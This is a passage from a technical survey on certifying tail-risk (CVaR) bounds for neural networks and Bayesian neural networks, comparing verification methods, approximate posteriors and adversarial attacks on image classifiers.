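Splitting the inputs is impractical for images with independent noise on every pixel. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the neurons instead. A ReLU neuron is linear if its input stays on one side of zero, so they treat the two sides as separate cases. Within each case, linear bound propagation gives linear functions above and below the output. The probability of a case then lies between the probabilities of two polytopes in the input space. They add these bounds over all cases and split more neurons until the total is precise enough. They prove that the procedure ends after finitely many splits for ReLU networks.

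In their tests, a program had two minutes to determine whether a network keeps the required margin under Gaussian noise with probability at least 0.95. On MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, one version of BaB-prob solved every case, while the program of Boetius and colleagues solved 23%. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, that version of BaB-prob solved 48% and the program of Boetius and colleagues solved 92%. Splitting neurons therefore helps mainly when there are many inputs.

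But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and Tsiotras estimate the polytopes' probabilities by random sampling, since computing them exactly takes too long in high dimensions. Their experimental certificates are therefore statistical, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ in nearly all cases. Plain sampling can reach the same confidence with little computation. If 180 random inputs produce no violation, the property holds with probability at least 0.95, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴. BaB-prob would offer more than sampling if one could compute guaranteed bounds on the polytopes' probabilities.

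*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) relies on sampling from the start. It fits a set around sampled outputs, like the polytope in RAC-BNN, and bounds the probability that an output falls outside the set. But it chooses the set partly by how safe the set's worst point is, because the smallest ball around the samples can extend into the unsafe region even when the outputs don't. The method works for any network and input distribution, and its guarantee is statistical.

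### Bounding the whole distribution function

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) bounds the distribution function F at every point of the output range. A ReLU network with fixed weights divides the input space into polytopes, on each of which the output is linear in the input. If the input density is piecewise polynomial with finitely many pieces, one can integrate it exactly over the part of each polytope where the output is at most s. The sum of these integrals is F(s).

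For smooth activations such as tanh, they construct piecewise linear functions just above and just below each activation. This gives two ReLU networks with the original output between them. They bound a general input density from above and below in the same way. To bound CVaR, one sets p_k to one minus their lower bound on F at s_k.

The published tests use small networks with one to three random inputs. For a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons on a diabetes dataset, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.013. On iris and wine datasets, the average gap ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. A gap of 0.013 throughout the tail could add 0.27(M − t) to the CVaR bound at α = 0.05, and a gap above 0.05 could leave the ceiling as the only bound. However, Kofnov and colleagues find that the bounds are tightest where F is nearly flat, which often includes the far tail, so the gap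 there is probably smaller than these averages.

The method is hard to scale to larger networks mainly because the number of polytopes can grow as the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. It also requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box. With Gaussian noise, one has to add the probability outside the box to every p_k.

### Unknown dependence between inputs

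All of these calculations need the joint distribution of the inputs, but an engineer may know how each sensor errs without knowing whether the errors occur together. Dependence between the inputs can greatly change the tail probability. For example, if the loss is (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the loss exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.02 when the inputs are independent and 0.1 when they are always equal. Other forms of dependence can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 0.2.

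Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, bound probabilities over all the dependences that the user considers possible. They describe each input by an interval belief structure, a list of intervals with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each. The dependence enters through a copula, the function C that links the separate distributions to the joint one:

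P(x₁ ≤ a, x₂ ≤ b) = C(P(x₁ ≤ a), P(x₂ ≤ b))

An imprecise copula gives only lower and upper limits on C. The probability that two inputs fall in a rectangle is the sum of C at two opposite corners minus the sum of C at the other two. Its upper bound uses the upper limit for the added terms and the lower limit for the subtracted terms. If nothing is known about the dependence, the probability that two uniform inputs both exceed 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.5, whereas under independence it is 0.25.

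Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues carry the intervals and the limits on C through each layer of a network with fixed weights. The calculation quickly becomes large, since ten intervals for each of five inputs produce 100,000 combinations in a single weighted sum. The bounds can also become loose. In the example with two uniform inputs, the probability of each quarter of the unit square has an upper bound of 0.5, so the four bounds add up to 2 rather than 1.

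Converting such probabilities to CVaR makes the bound slightly looser still. The CVaR of an average is at most the average of the CVaRs, so no dependence between x₁ and x₂ can raise the 5% CVaR of their average above 0.975. Using the largest possible tail probability at each threshold gives a bound of 0.988, however closely the thresholds are spaced, because no single dependence reaches the maximum at every threshold.

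The table summarises what the methods for fixed weights assume.

| Method | Network | Input distribution | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | Lipschitz continuous | formula for the probability of a box | deterministic |
| Li and colleagues | feedforward, including activations other than ReLU | Gaussian | deterministic |
| Wang and Tsiotras | completeness proved for ReLU | Gaussian in the tests, others possible | statistical in the tests |
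| Kofnov and colleagues | continuous, monotone, piecewise differentiable activations | piecewise continuous density on a bounded box | deterministic |
| Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues | fully connected | limits on each input's distribution and on their dependence | deterministic |

### Sampling the weights and verifying over the inputs

Each of these tools can bound the CVaR over inputs of one sampled network. To bound the joint CVaR over inputs and weights, one fixes a threshold t in advance and draws L weight vectors independently from the posterior. For each network w, a verifier computes an upper bound U(w) on the expected excess over t, averaged over the inputs. The average of the U(w), plus a margin for the error from sampling only L networks, bounds the joint expected excess. Dividing this bound by α and adding t gives the bound on CVaR. The inputs add no sampling error, and any slack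 in the verifier only raises the bound.

All the networks must share the same t, because averaging each network's own CVaR would estimate b, which can be smaller than the joint CVaR.

In the running example, the expected excess for a weight w above t is (w − t)²/(2w), so a perfect verifier would return this value. The table compares three ways of using the drawn networks, with t = 0.7, α = δ = 0.05 and the empirical Bernstein margin from the two-sample method. As before, the bounds are computed from the exact distribution instead of a random run.

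| Treatment of the inputs | Bound with 1,000 networks | Bound with 10,000 networks |
|---|---|---|
| one random input per network | 0.895 | 0.817 |
| 100 random inputs per network | 0.868 | 0.809 |
| exact average over all inputs | 0.868 | 0.809 |

Verification does better than a single random input, but barely better than 100 random inputs drawn afresh for each network. The excess over a fixed t is an ordinary average, so inner sampling causes no bias, unlike in the nested CVaR estimates discussed earlier. The L averages are also independent, because no two networks share an input.

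Certifying sampled networks takes much longer than running them on sampled inputs. If certifying one network takes 21 seconds, as in the collision-avoidance tests, certifying 1,000 takes almost six hours, and separate queries for several thresholds would take longer. Running 1,000 small networks on 100 inputs each takes seconds. It is usually better to sample both the weights and the inputs when the input distribution is known and posterior draws take little computation.

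Verification can still help if it also gives an upper limit on U(w) for every possible network. In the example, no weight exceeds 1, so U(w) is at most 0.045 instead of the 0.3 used in the margin. With this limit, 1,000 networks are enough for a bound of 0.824.

The hybrid also has a clear advantage when the posterior is a short list of networks, such as an ensemble of twenty. Certifying every network and averaging the results leaves no sampling error, so a deterministic verifier gives a deterministic bound on the joint CVaR for that list.

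Sampling inputs does not work for e, the CVaR over networks of the largest loss in T, because random inputs can miss the worst one. The precedent for this case is *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Cardelli and colleagues, which estimates the probability that a network drawn from the posterior changes its output by more than a set amount somewhere in T. The method repeatedly draws a weight vector and checks the resulting network with a verifier for fixed weights. The share of networks that fail is the estimate. Any sampler and any such verifier will do, and the experiments cover Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and dropout.

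Every draw requires a full verification, so the number of draws matters. The standard Chernoff bound requires 73,778 draws for an estimate within 0.005 of the truth with a failure probability of 0.05. Cardelli and colleagues use a sharper bound by Massart, which needs fewer draws when the probability being estimated is close to 0 or 1. Because that probability is unknown, they compute a confidence interval for it after each draw and stop once the sample is large enough for every value in the interval. If the interval's upper end is 0.005 and the interval uses 0.01 of the 0.05 failure probability, about 2,070 draws suffice. Because they check the interval after every draw, a valid guarantee requires a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval.

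An error as small as 0.005 is useful here. If a failure can bring the margin up to 1 and other networks have margins of at most 0, a true failure probability that could be as high as 0.006 gives a bound on e of 0.12 at α = 0.05. With an error of 0.05, the bound would be 1, the largest possible value. Each verification provides more information if it records a certified upper bound u(w) on the largest loss in T instead of a yes or no. Applying the two-sample method to max(u(w) − t, 0) then bounds e directly. If the verifier runs out of time, setting u(w) = M keeps the bound valid.

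### Replacing the output distribution by a mixture of Gaussians

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024), by the researchers who developed BNN-DP, avoids sampling the weights. It replaces the BNN's output distribution with a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted combination of Gaussian distributions, and proves an upper bound on the distance between the two. Like BNN-DP, it assumes that the weights of different layers are independent.

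For a fixed input and Gaussian weights, the first layer's weighted sums are exactly Gaussian. The calculation then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a finite set of points and give each one the probability of the region closest to it. This replaces the Gaussian with a discrete distribution.
2. Apply the activation function to each point, which is exact.
3. Multiply each point by the next layer's random weights. Each point produces one Gaussian, so the result is a mixture.
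4. Merge similar Gaussians to keep the mixture small.

Adams and colleagues measure the errors from steps 1 and 4 with W2, a Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root. They then carry the error bounds forward to the output. Using more points and more Gaussians can make the total error arbitrarily small.

Since W1 never exceeds W2, the Wasserstein property of CVaR gives

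CVaR(Z) ≤ CVaR(Z′) + L · W2/α

where Z′ is the loss under the mixture and L limits how fast the loss changes with the output. If the loss is the output itself, the rectifier formula gives the expected excess of each Gaussian in the mixture, so one can compute CVaR(Z′) without sampling.

With a bound on W2, the error in CVaR is at most L · W2/√α, which is tighter than dividing by α. In the dual form of CVaR, the weights on the outcomes average 1 and never exceed 1/α, so their mean square is at most 1/α, and the error bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This error bound is derived here, not taken from the paper. At α = 0.05, it multiplies L · W2 by 4.5 instead of 20. If the mixture has a CVaR of 0.80, W2 is at most 0.01 and L = 1, the resulting bound on CVaR is 0.845 instead of 1.00.

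The loss does not need an upper bound, because the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability has to move. But a small Wasserstein distance constrains a tail probability only weakly. If the mixture puts a tenth of its probability at 0.499, all of that tenth can move to 0.5, crossing any threshold in between, within a W1 distance of 0.0001. This move changes CVaR by at most 0.001. A mixture approximation is therefore better suited to bounding CVaR directly than to supplying the probabilities p_k.

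The smallest error that can be proven depends on the width of the layers. For a single standard Gaussian, the best two-point approximation has a W2 error of 0.60, and the best ten-point approximation has an error of about 0.15. If the loss were that Gaussian, even the ten-point approximation would add 0.68 to a CVaR bound at α = 0.05. In a layer of independent neurons, the squared errors add up, and two points for each of 64 neurons already give 2⁶⁴ combinations. The weights of later layers can shrink or enlarge the error before it reaches the output.

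Adams and colleagues find that mixtures with relatively few Gaussians are usually accurate in their experiments, which include MNIST and CIFAR-10, although computation increases with depth. They judge accuracy by a distance estimated from samples, but a certificate has to use the proven distance. L · W2 must be no more than 0.011 for the proven distance to add at most 0.05 to the CVaR bound at α = 0.05.

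The published guarantee covers a finite set of inputs instead of a whole region T. But the method accepts random inputs, since one can treat Gaussian input noise as an additional random layer. The output distribution then includes the randomness of both the inputs and the weights, and the bound applies to the joint CVaR.

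## Allowing for a wrong input model or an approximate posterior

Every certificate depends on the two distributions that the analyst supplies, one for the inputs and one for the weights. A correctly proved bound can still be false for the real system if, for instance, the camera is noisier than the input model assumes. The analyst can account for such errors by adding a correction to the bound, but the usual corrections contain a factor of 1/α. This factor is 20 at α = 0.05, so a small error in either distribution can make the bound useless.

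### Inputs close to the model

Suppose the true inputs x′ have a distribution at Wasserstein distance r from that of the modelled inputs x. Pair x with x′ so that they are a distance r apart on average, and run the same network on both, with weights drawn independently of the pair. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the input, the two losses differ by at most Lr on average. By the Wasserstein property of CVaR derived earlier, it follows that

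CVaR under the true inputs ≤ CVaR under the model + Lr/α

Because the weights are independent of the pair, the posterior average of each network's own L can replace a single L that holds for every network. This matters for Gaussian weights, which are unbounded, so no finite L holds for every network.

In the running example y = wx, a network's L is its weight w, which averages 0.5. Suppose every input that the model places between 0.9 and 1 is really equal to 1. Then r = 0.005, the correction is 0.5 × 0.005/0.05 = 0.05, and the bound rises from 0.798 to 0.848. The exact CVaR with these inputs is 0.821.

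For images the correction is usually too large. If the noise on each of 784 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.10, r is 0.28, because a vector of 784 independent standard Gaussians has an average length of 28. The correction at α = 0.05 is then 5.6L, so L must be below 0.018 to keep the correction under 0.1. It is better to measure the error in a quantity with few dimensions. If the modelled camera angle is off by one degree on average, and the loss changes by at most 0.005 per degree, the correction at the same α is 0.1.

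### Inputs with only a known mean and covariance

Sometimes the analyst has no model to start from, only a mean and a covariance. For a scalar loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest possible CVaR is μ + σ√((1 − α)/α), the bound used earlier to check moment matching. It follows from the dual form of CVaR, whose weights q average 1 and never exceed 1/α. For any such weights,

E[qZ] − μ = E[(q − 1)(Z − μ)] ≤ σ · (standard deviation of q)

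by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since q² is at most q/α, its mean is at most 1/α, and the variance of q is at most 1/α − 1.

No smaller bound is valid for every distribution, because this one is reached when the loss equals μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) with probability α and a single lower value otherwise.

For wx, where the bound is 1.21, this distribution has a loss of 0.199 in 95% of cases and 1.21 in the other 5%, which is impossible for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Adding this limit lowers the bound only to 1, because a loss on [0, 1] with the same mean and variance can equal 1 in 5% of cases.

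### Carrying moments through a network

Engineers more often know the moments of the inputs than those of the loss. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, treats the case of known input moments for networks with fixed weights. He aims to prove that the CVaR of some function of the output is at most zero for every input distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.

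The method relies on the fact that the mean of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance of its argument. Let g(x) be a loss, and let q(x) be a quadratic function that is never below zero and never below g(x) − β. Then q lies above the excess of g over β, so for every input distribution with the given moments

CVaR(g) ≤ β + E[q(x)]/α

If g is itself quadratic, the lowest such bound equals the worst-case CVaR, and one can find it by semidefinite programming. This means minimising a linear function under the condition that certain matrices are positive semidefinite, or in other words that their quadratic forms are never negative. Here the program is

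minimise β + Tr(ΩN)/α subject to N ⪰ 0 and N − G ⪰ 0

where N is the matrix of q, G is the matrix of g − β, and Ω holds the first and second moments of the input.

A network's output is not a quadratic function of its input, but quadratic constraints can describe each ReLU neuron. If v = ReLU(u), then v ≥ 0, v ≥ u and v(v − u) = 0. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas had already used such constraints to verify networks over bounded input sets. Kishida combines three quadratic forms in a vector that contains the inputs, all hidden values and the constant 1:

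- an input form with matrix P, chosen so that the worst-case CVaR of its negative is at most 0;
- an activation form with matrix Q, a weighted sum of the neurons' constraints that is never negative for values the network can produce;
- an output form with matrix S, whose CVaR is to be kept at or below 0.

The matrix condition is

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

so the three forms never add up to more than zero. The output form is then at most the negative of the input form for every input, and by monotonicity its worst-case CVaR is also at most zero. Kishida notes that the condition and the cost of checking it are essentially the same as in Fazlyab's work, and that the CVaR reading required a new proof.

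A single neuron is enough to show the mechanism. Let the output be v = ReLU(x), where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Because v(v − x) = 0, for any s > 0

(x + s)²/(4s) − v = (x + s − 2v)²/(4s) ≥ 0

The quadratic on the left therefore lies above the output everywhere. With s = √(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.36, its worst-case CVaR at α = 0.05 is also 4.36. The output has exactly this CVaR under the two-valued input distribution above, so the bound is tight here. With many neurons, the quadratic constraints usually leave some slack. This example was calculated directly and does not come from Kishida.

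### The same ellipsoids as Chebyshev's inequality

For zero-mean inputs in n dimensions, the squared distance Y = xᵀΣ⁻¹x has mean n. Its worst-case CVaR is n/α, because Y is never negative and its tail can account for the whole mean. The multivariate Chebyshev inequality gives the same threshold, since it bounds the probability that Y exceeds n/α by α. Kishida notes this match in Lemma 4.1. For a fixed ellipsoid shape, the CVaR method and the older confidence method of Fazlyab and colleagues give the same input set, and therefore the same output ellipsoid.

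Kishida confirms this for a two-dimensional control system whose controller has three hidden neurons. The two methods produced identical ellipsoids, and some samples from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution fell outside them. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds an average over the tail, not every outcome. The CVaR version has the advantage of also accepting polytopes and other shapes.

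The ellipsoids are large because they have to cover every distribution. For 64 inputs and α = 0.2, the limit on Y is 320. If the inputs were Gaussian, the largest fifth of the values of Y would average about 80.

### The digits experiment

Kishida's classification test uses 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, which classifies 98% of test images correctly. Kishida drew artificial inputs from six families of distributions, all with the mean and covariance of the images labelled "6". The table uses α = 0.2 and shows the score for "6" minus the highest other score, so larger values are better here.

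| Input distribution | Mean lead of "6" | Standard deviation | Classified as "6" | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 1.135 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 1.927 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 2.797 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 2.379 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 2.266 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 4.344 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

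An analyst who assumed normal inputs would expect a comfortable lead of 4.28 in the worst fifth of cases. That lead disappears under Student's t inputs with the same mean and covariance. The mean lead also falls, but by much less, so the choice of distribution family affects the tail more than the mean.

The experiment doesn't test the certificate, because Kishida describes checking the input condition but doesn't report whether it held. The printed classification condition also has the wrong sign. It requires the CVaR of f_c − f_i to be at most zero, where f_c is the score of the correct class and f_i that of a rival. Since CVaR averages the largest values, this would certify that the correct class scores below the rival. The difference should be f_i − f_c.

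The matrix S that follows has a related problem. Its quadratic form sums the products (f_c − f_i)(f_c − f_j) with non-negative coefficients, and these products are positive when the correct class c scores higher than both i and j. Requiring the CVaR of this sum to be at most zero therefore rules out good outcomes.

One can repair both by using the linear loss f_i − f_c, which the theorem covers as a special case of a quadratic loss, and checking the condition once for each of the nine rivals. But the table measures the lead over whichever rival is strongest, and the tail of that lead can be worse than the tail of the lead over any fixed rival. One can bound it by fixing a common threshold t ≥ 0, adding up the nine worst-case expected excesses over t, dividing the sum by α and then adding t.

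### What random weights would require

In a BNN, the weights W and the input x in the weighted sum u = Wx are both unknown, so the constraint v(v − u) = 0 contains products of three unknowns and is no longer quadratic. One could introduce a new variable for every product and constrain it with McCormick's inequalities. For the digits network, this would add 2,410 weights and biases and 2,368 products to a matrix that now has 97 rows. McCormick's inequalities also need a finite interval for each weight, which a Gaussian posterior doesn't provide.

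It seems more practical to sample the weights and treat the inputs by Kishida's method, as in the hybrid certificates of the previous section. For each sampled network and a threshold t common to all, a semidefinite program finds a quadratic function of x that lies above the loss's excess over t. The mean of this function bounds the network's expected excess for every input distribution with the given moments. Averaging these bounds over the networks and adding a margin for sampling error then gives a bound on the joint CVaR that holds for all these distributions. If the loss is at most M, one can cap each network's bound at M − t, which gives the upper limit that the sampling inequality requires. This extension is derived directly here and does not appear in Kishida's paper.

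Treating every layer's output as Gaussian and passing only its mean and covariance through the random layers does not give a certified bound. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) computes the moments after each activation exactly, but notes that multiplying random weights by random layer inputs adds error even in a BNN with one hidden layer.

### An approximate posterior

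If the deployed system draws its weights from an approximate posterior, such as a variational posterior or dropout, a certificate for that distribution describes the system as it runs and needs no correction. A correction is needed when the CVaR is used as a measure of the uncertainty that remains given the training data, because the true posterior defines that uncertainty.

Let τ be the total variation distance between the two posteriors. With the same inputs, the distributions of the loss are also at most τ apart. The excess over t lies between 0 and M − t, and its mean is the area under the curve of its tail probabilities over that range. Each of these probabilities changes by at most τ, so the mean changes by at most τ(M − t), and

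CVaR under the true posterior ≤ t + {expected excess under the approximation + τ(M − t)}/α

If t is the VaR of the approximation, the right-hand side is the approximation's CVaR plus τ(M − t)/α, and this added term is at most range · τ/α. When τ = α, the right-hand side is at least M for every t, so a 5% CVaR bound is no better than the trivial bound M once τ reaches 0.05. For wx with τ = 0.01, choosing the best t gives a bound of 0.855, while adding range · τ/α to the approximation's CVaR gives 0.998.

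The final value of the variational objective doesn't determine τ, because the objective differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence by an unknown constant. Even if the divergence were known, Pinsker's inequality, τ ≤ √(KL/2), would prove that τ is at most 0.01 only if the divergence were at most 0.0002.

A bound on the ratio of the densities would work better. If the true posterior density is at most c times the approximate one everywhere, the true expected excess is at most c times the approximate one, and the true CVaR at α is at most the approximate CVaR at α/c. With c = 2, this gives a bound of 0.855 for wx. But there may be no useful c if the approximate posterior is a Gaussian that has thin tails or covers only one of several peaks.

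Distances between weight distributions can also be large when the networks behave alike. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show how swapping hidden neurons, along with their weights, multiplies the peaks of the posterior without changing the function. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and its posterior has two well-separated peaks that differ only by swapping them. An approximation that matches one peak perfectly and misses the other has τ = 1/2, although its loss distribution is exactly right.

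Toure and Stephens (2026) give a more extreme case in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. They write each weight matrix as a product of two thin random matrices, and prove that the product lies in a set of zero volume. The total variation distance between this low-rank posterior and any posterior with a density is therefore 1. Yet in their test on deaths in intensive care, the low-rank and the full Gaussian posterior ranked patients equally well, both with an area under the curve of 0.895. One should therefore try to bound τ for the outputs or the loss rather than for the weights.

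### How far approximations are from long Monte Carlo runs

Izmailov and colleagues measured such a distance in 2021, using long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. For each test image, they averaged the class probabilities over the posterior and computed the total variation distance from the HMC average. They then averaged this distance over images. All methods used the same network trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for artificially corrupted versions of the images.

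| Method | Distance from HMC | Accuracy | Distance, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 0.074 | 89.6% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 0.099 | 89.6% | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.110 | 89.3% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 88.5% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 0.136 | 86.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
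| One ordinary network | 0.190 | 83.4% | 0.334 | 71.0% |

These figures are lower limits on τ for the outputs, because averaging over the posterior can only bring two distributions closer. All of them exceed 0.05, so at α = 0.05 the total variation correction gives no useful bound for any method here. That includes one HMC chain measured against the others, although part of its 0.074 comes from the finite number of draws. The CVaR may still be accurate, but this distance cannot rule out a large error.

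A small distance between averages would not guarantee a similar tail risk either. If every network gives each of two classes probability 0.5, all the margins are 0. If half of the networks are instead certain of one class and half of the other, the average probabilities are still 0.5, but the 5% CVaR of the margin is 1.

HMC may also be unreliable as a reference for the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues point out that no test can guarantee convergence, since a chain may never reach the regions with most of the posterior's probability. Their results also show that a closer approximation to the posterior doesn't always predict better. On corrupted images, HMC was less accurate than all the approximations that took less compute, so a certificate for the exact posterior could be further from the real risk than one for a deep ensemble.

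Later work has made sampling faster but has not supplied a usable τ. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) process a small batch of data at each step and prove that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size. Without its constants, this rate does not give a number that a certificate can use, and they use the sampler to explore local peaks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports speedups of up to ten times over a standard adaptive form of HMC, but describes posteriors with many peaks as still difficult for current samplers. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) starts several chains from networks optimised by ordinary training, in order to reach more of the peaks.

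Researchers also disagree about whether sampling is worth the computation it requires. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that variational inference gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Markov chain sampling. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats full HMC as the gold standard, and repeats the claim that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

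Common standards for a good approximation are too lax for tail bounds. *Stacking Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025), a paper on Bayesian inference in general, counts an approximation as reasonable if the total variation distance between its marginals and the true ones, averaged over parameters, is below 0.2. At that threshold, the distance between the joint posteriors is at least 0.2, four times the value at which a 5% CVaR bound becomes empty.

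### Random noise and inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker who searches for a harmful input creates an input distribution that no noise model describes. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether BNNs resist such attacks, as several earlier papers had claimed. The attacker in these tests knows the posterior and can draw networks from it. At each step, the attacker averages the predictions of ten networks, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves the image in the direction that increases the loss. The table shows the paper's MNIST accuracies for a small convolutional network when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3.

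| Network | Clean images | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| BNN, variational inference | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| BNN, Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |

The accuracies are for the averaged prediction. Because averaging the outputs cannot raise the margin, a wrong averaged prediction means the CVaR over networks at that image is at least zero for every α. HMC kept more accuracy than variational inference or dropout under the one-step attack, but all three fell below 1% under the 40-step attack.

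Random noise of similar size did almost no damage. Feng and colleagues mixed clean digits with equally many noisy ones, where the noise on each pixel had a standard deviation of 0.3. They then rejected the inputs with the most uncertain predictions and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. This average was 99.95% with HMC. When they replaced the noisy digits with attacked ones, using an attack also designed to make the BNN's predictions confident, the average fell to 60% for HMC and to between 18% and 27% for the other posteriors. The lowest possible value in this test is 12.5%.

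Inputs that make a network fail can lie close to the original image and still be so improbable under noise that they hardly affect the CVaR. Suppose a network fails only if the changes to its 784 pixels add up to more than 16.2, and the noise on each pixel is drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.6, and by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds 16.2 with probability below 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a margin between −1 and 1, these failures add less than 0.000003 to the 5% CVaR. But an attacker can cause a failure by raising every pixel by 0.021, about a fifth of what the noise model allows. This attacker makes failure certain, whereas the adversary in the dual form of the 5% CVaR can make bad outcomes at most 20 times as likely.

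If an attacker can move each input by at most a distance r, and the Lipschitz constant L holds for every network, each loss rises by at most Lr. By monotonicity, the CVaR also rises by at most Lr, without the factor 1/α. Changing 784 pixels by 0.1 each gives r = 2.8, so L must be below 0.036 for this bound to guarantee an increase under 0.1. If L is larger, one needs a bound on e, the worst-input quantity defined earlier.

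Failing to find a harmful input is weaker evidence than such a bound. Earlier work reported that BNNs trained with HMC kept 97% accuracy under a 40-step attack, but the figure was 2.2% after Feng and colleagues corrected the code. The original code averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of attacking the averaged prediction, applied the softmax function twice, and let numerical overflow turn many gradients into zeros, so the attack often had no direction to follow.

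Attackers can also target the uncertainty estimate. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) changes MNIST images to shift either the entropy of a variational BNN's predictions or the whole predictive distribution. A system that refers uncertain cases to a human therefore needs a certificate for a loss that counts both confident errors and needless referrals.

Training on attacked inputs is the usual defence. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models the attacker's changes as a random process and trains variational BNNs on the resulting inputs, in some versions mixed equally with clean data. Such training changes the posterior, so any certificate must be recomputed, and it still holds only for the attacks or input regions it covers. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes bounds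 for posteriors trained in a broadly similar way, but mainly for linear regression.
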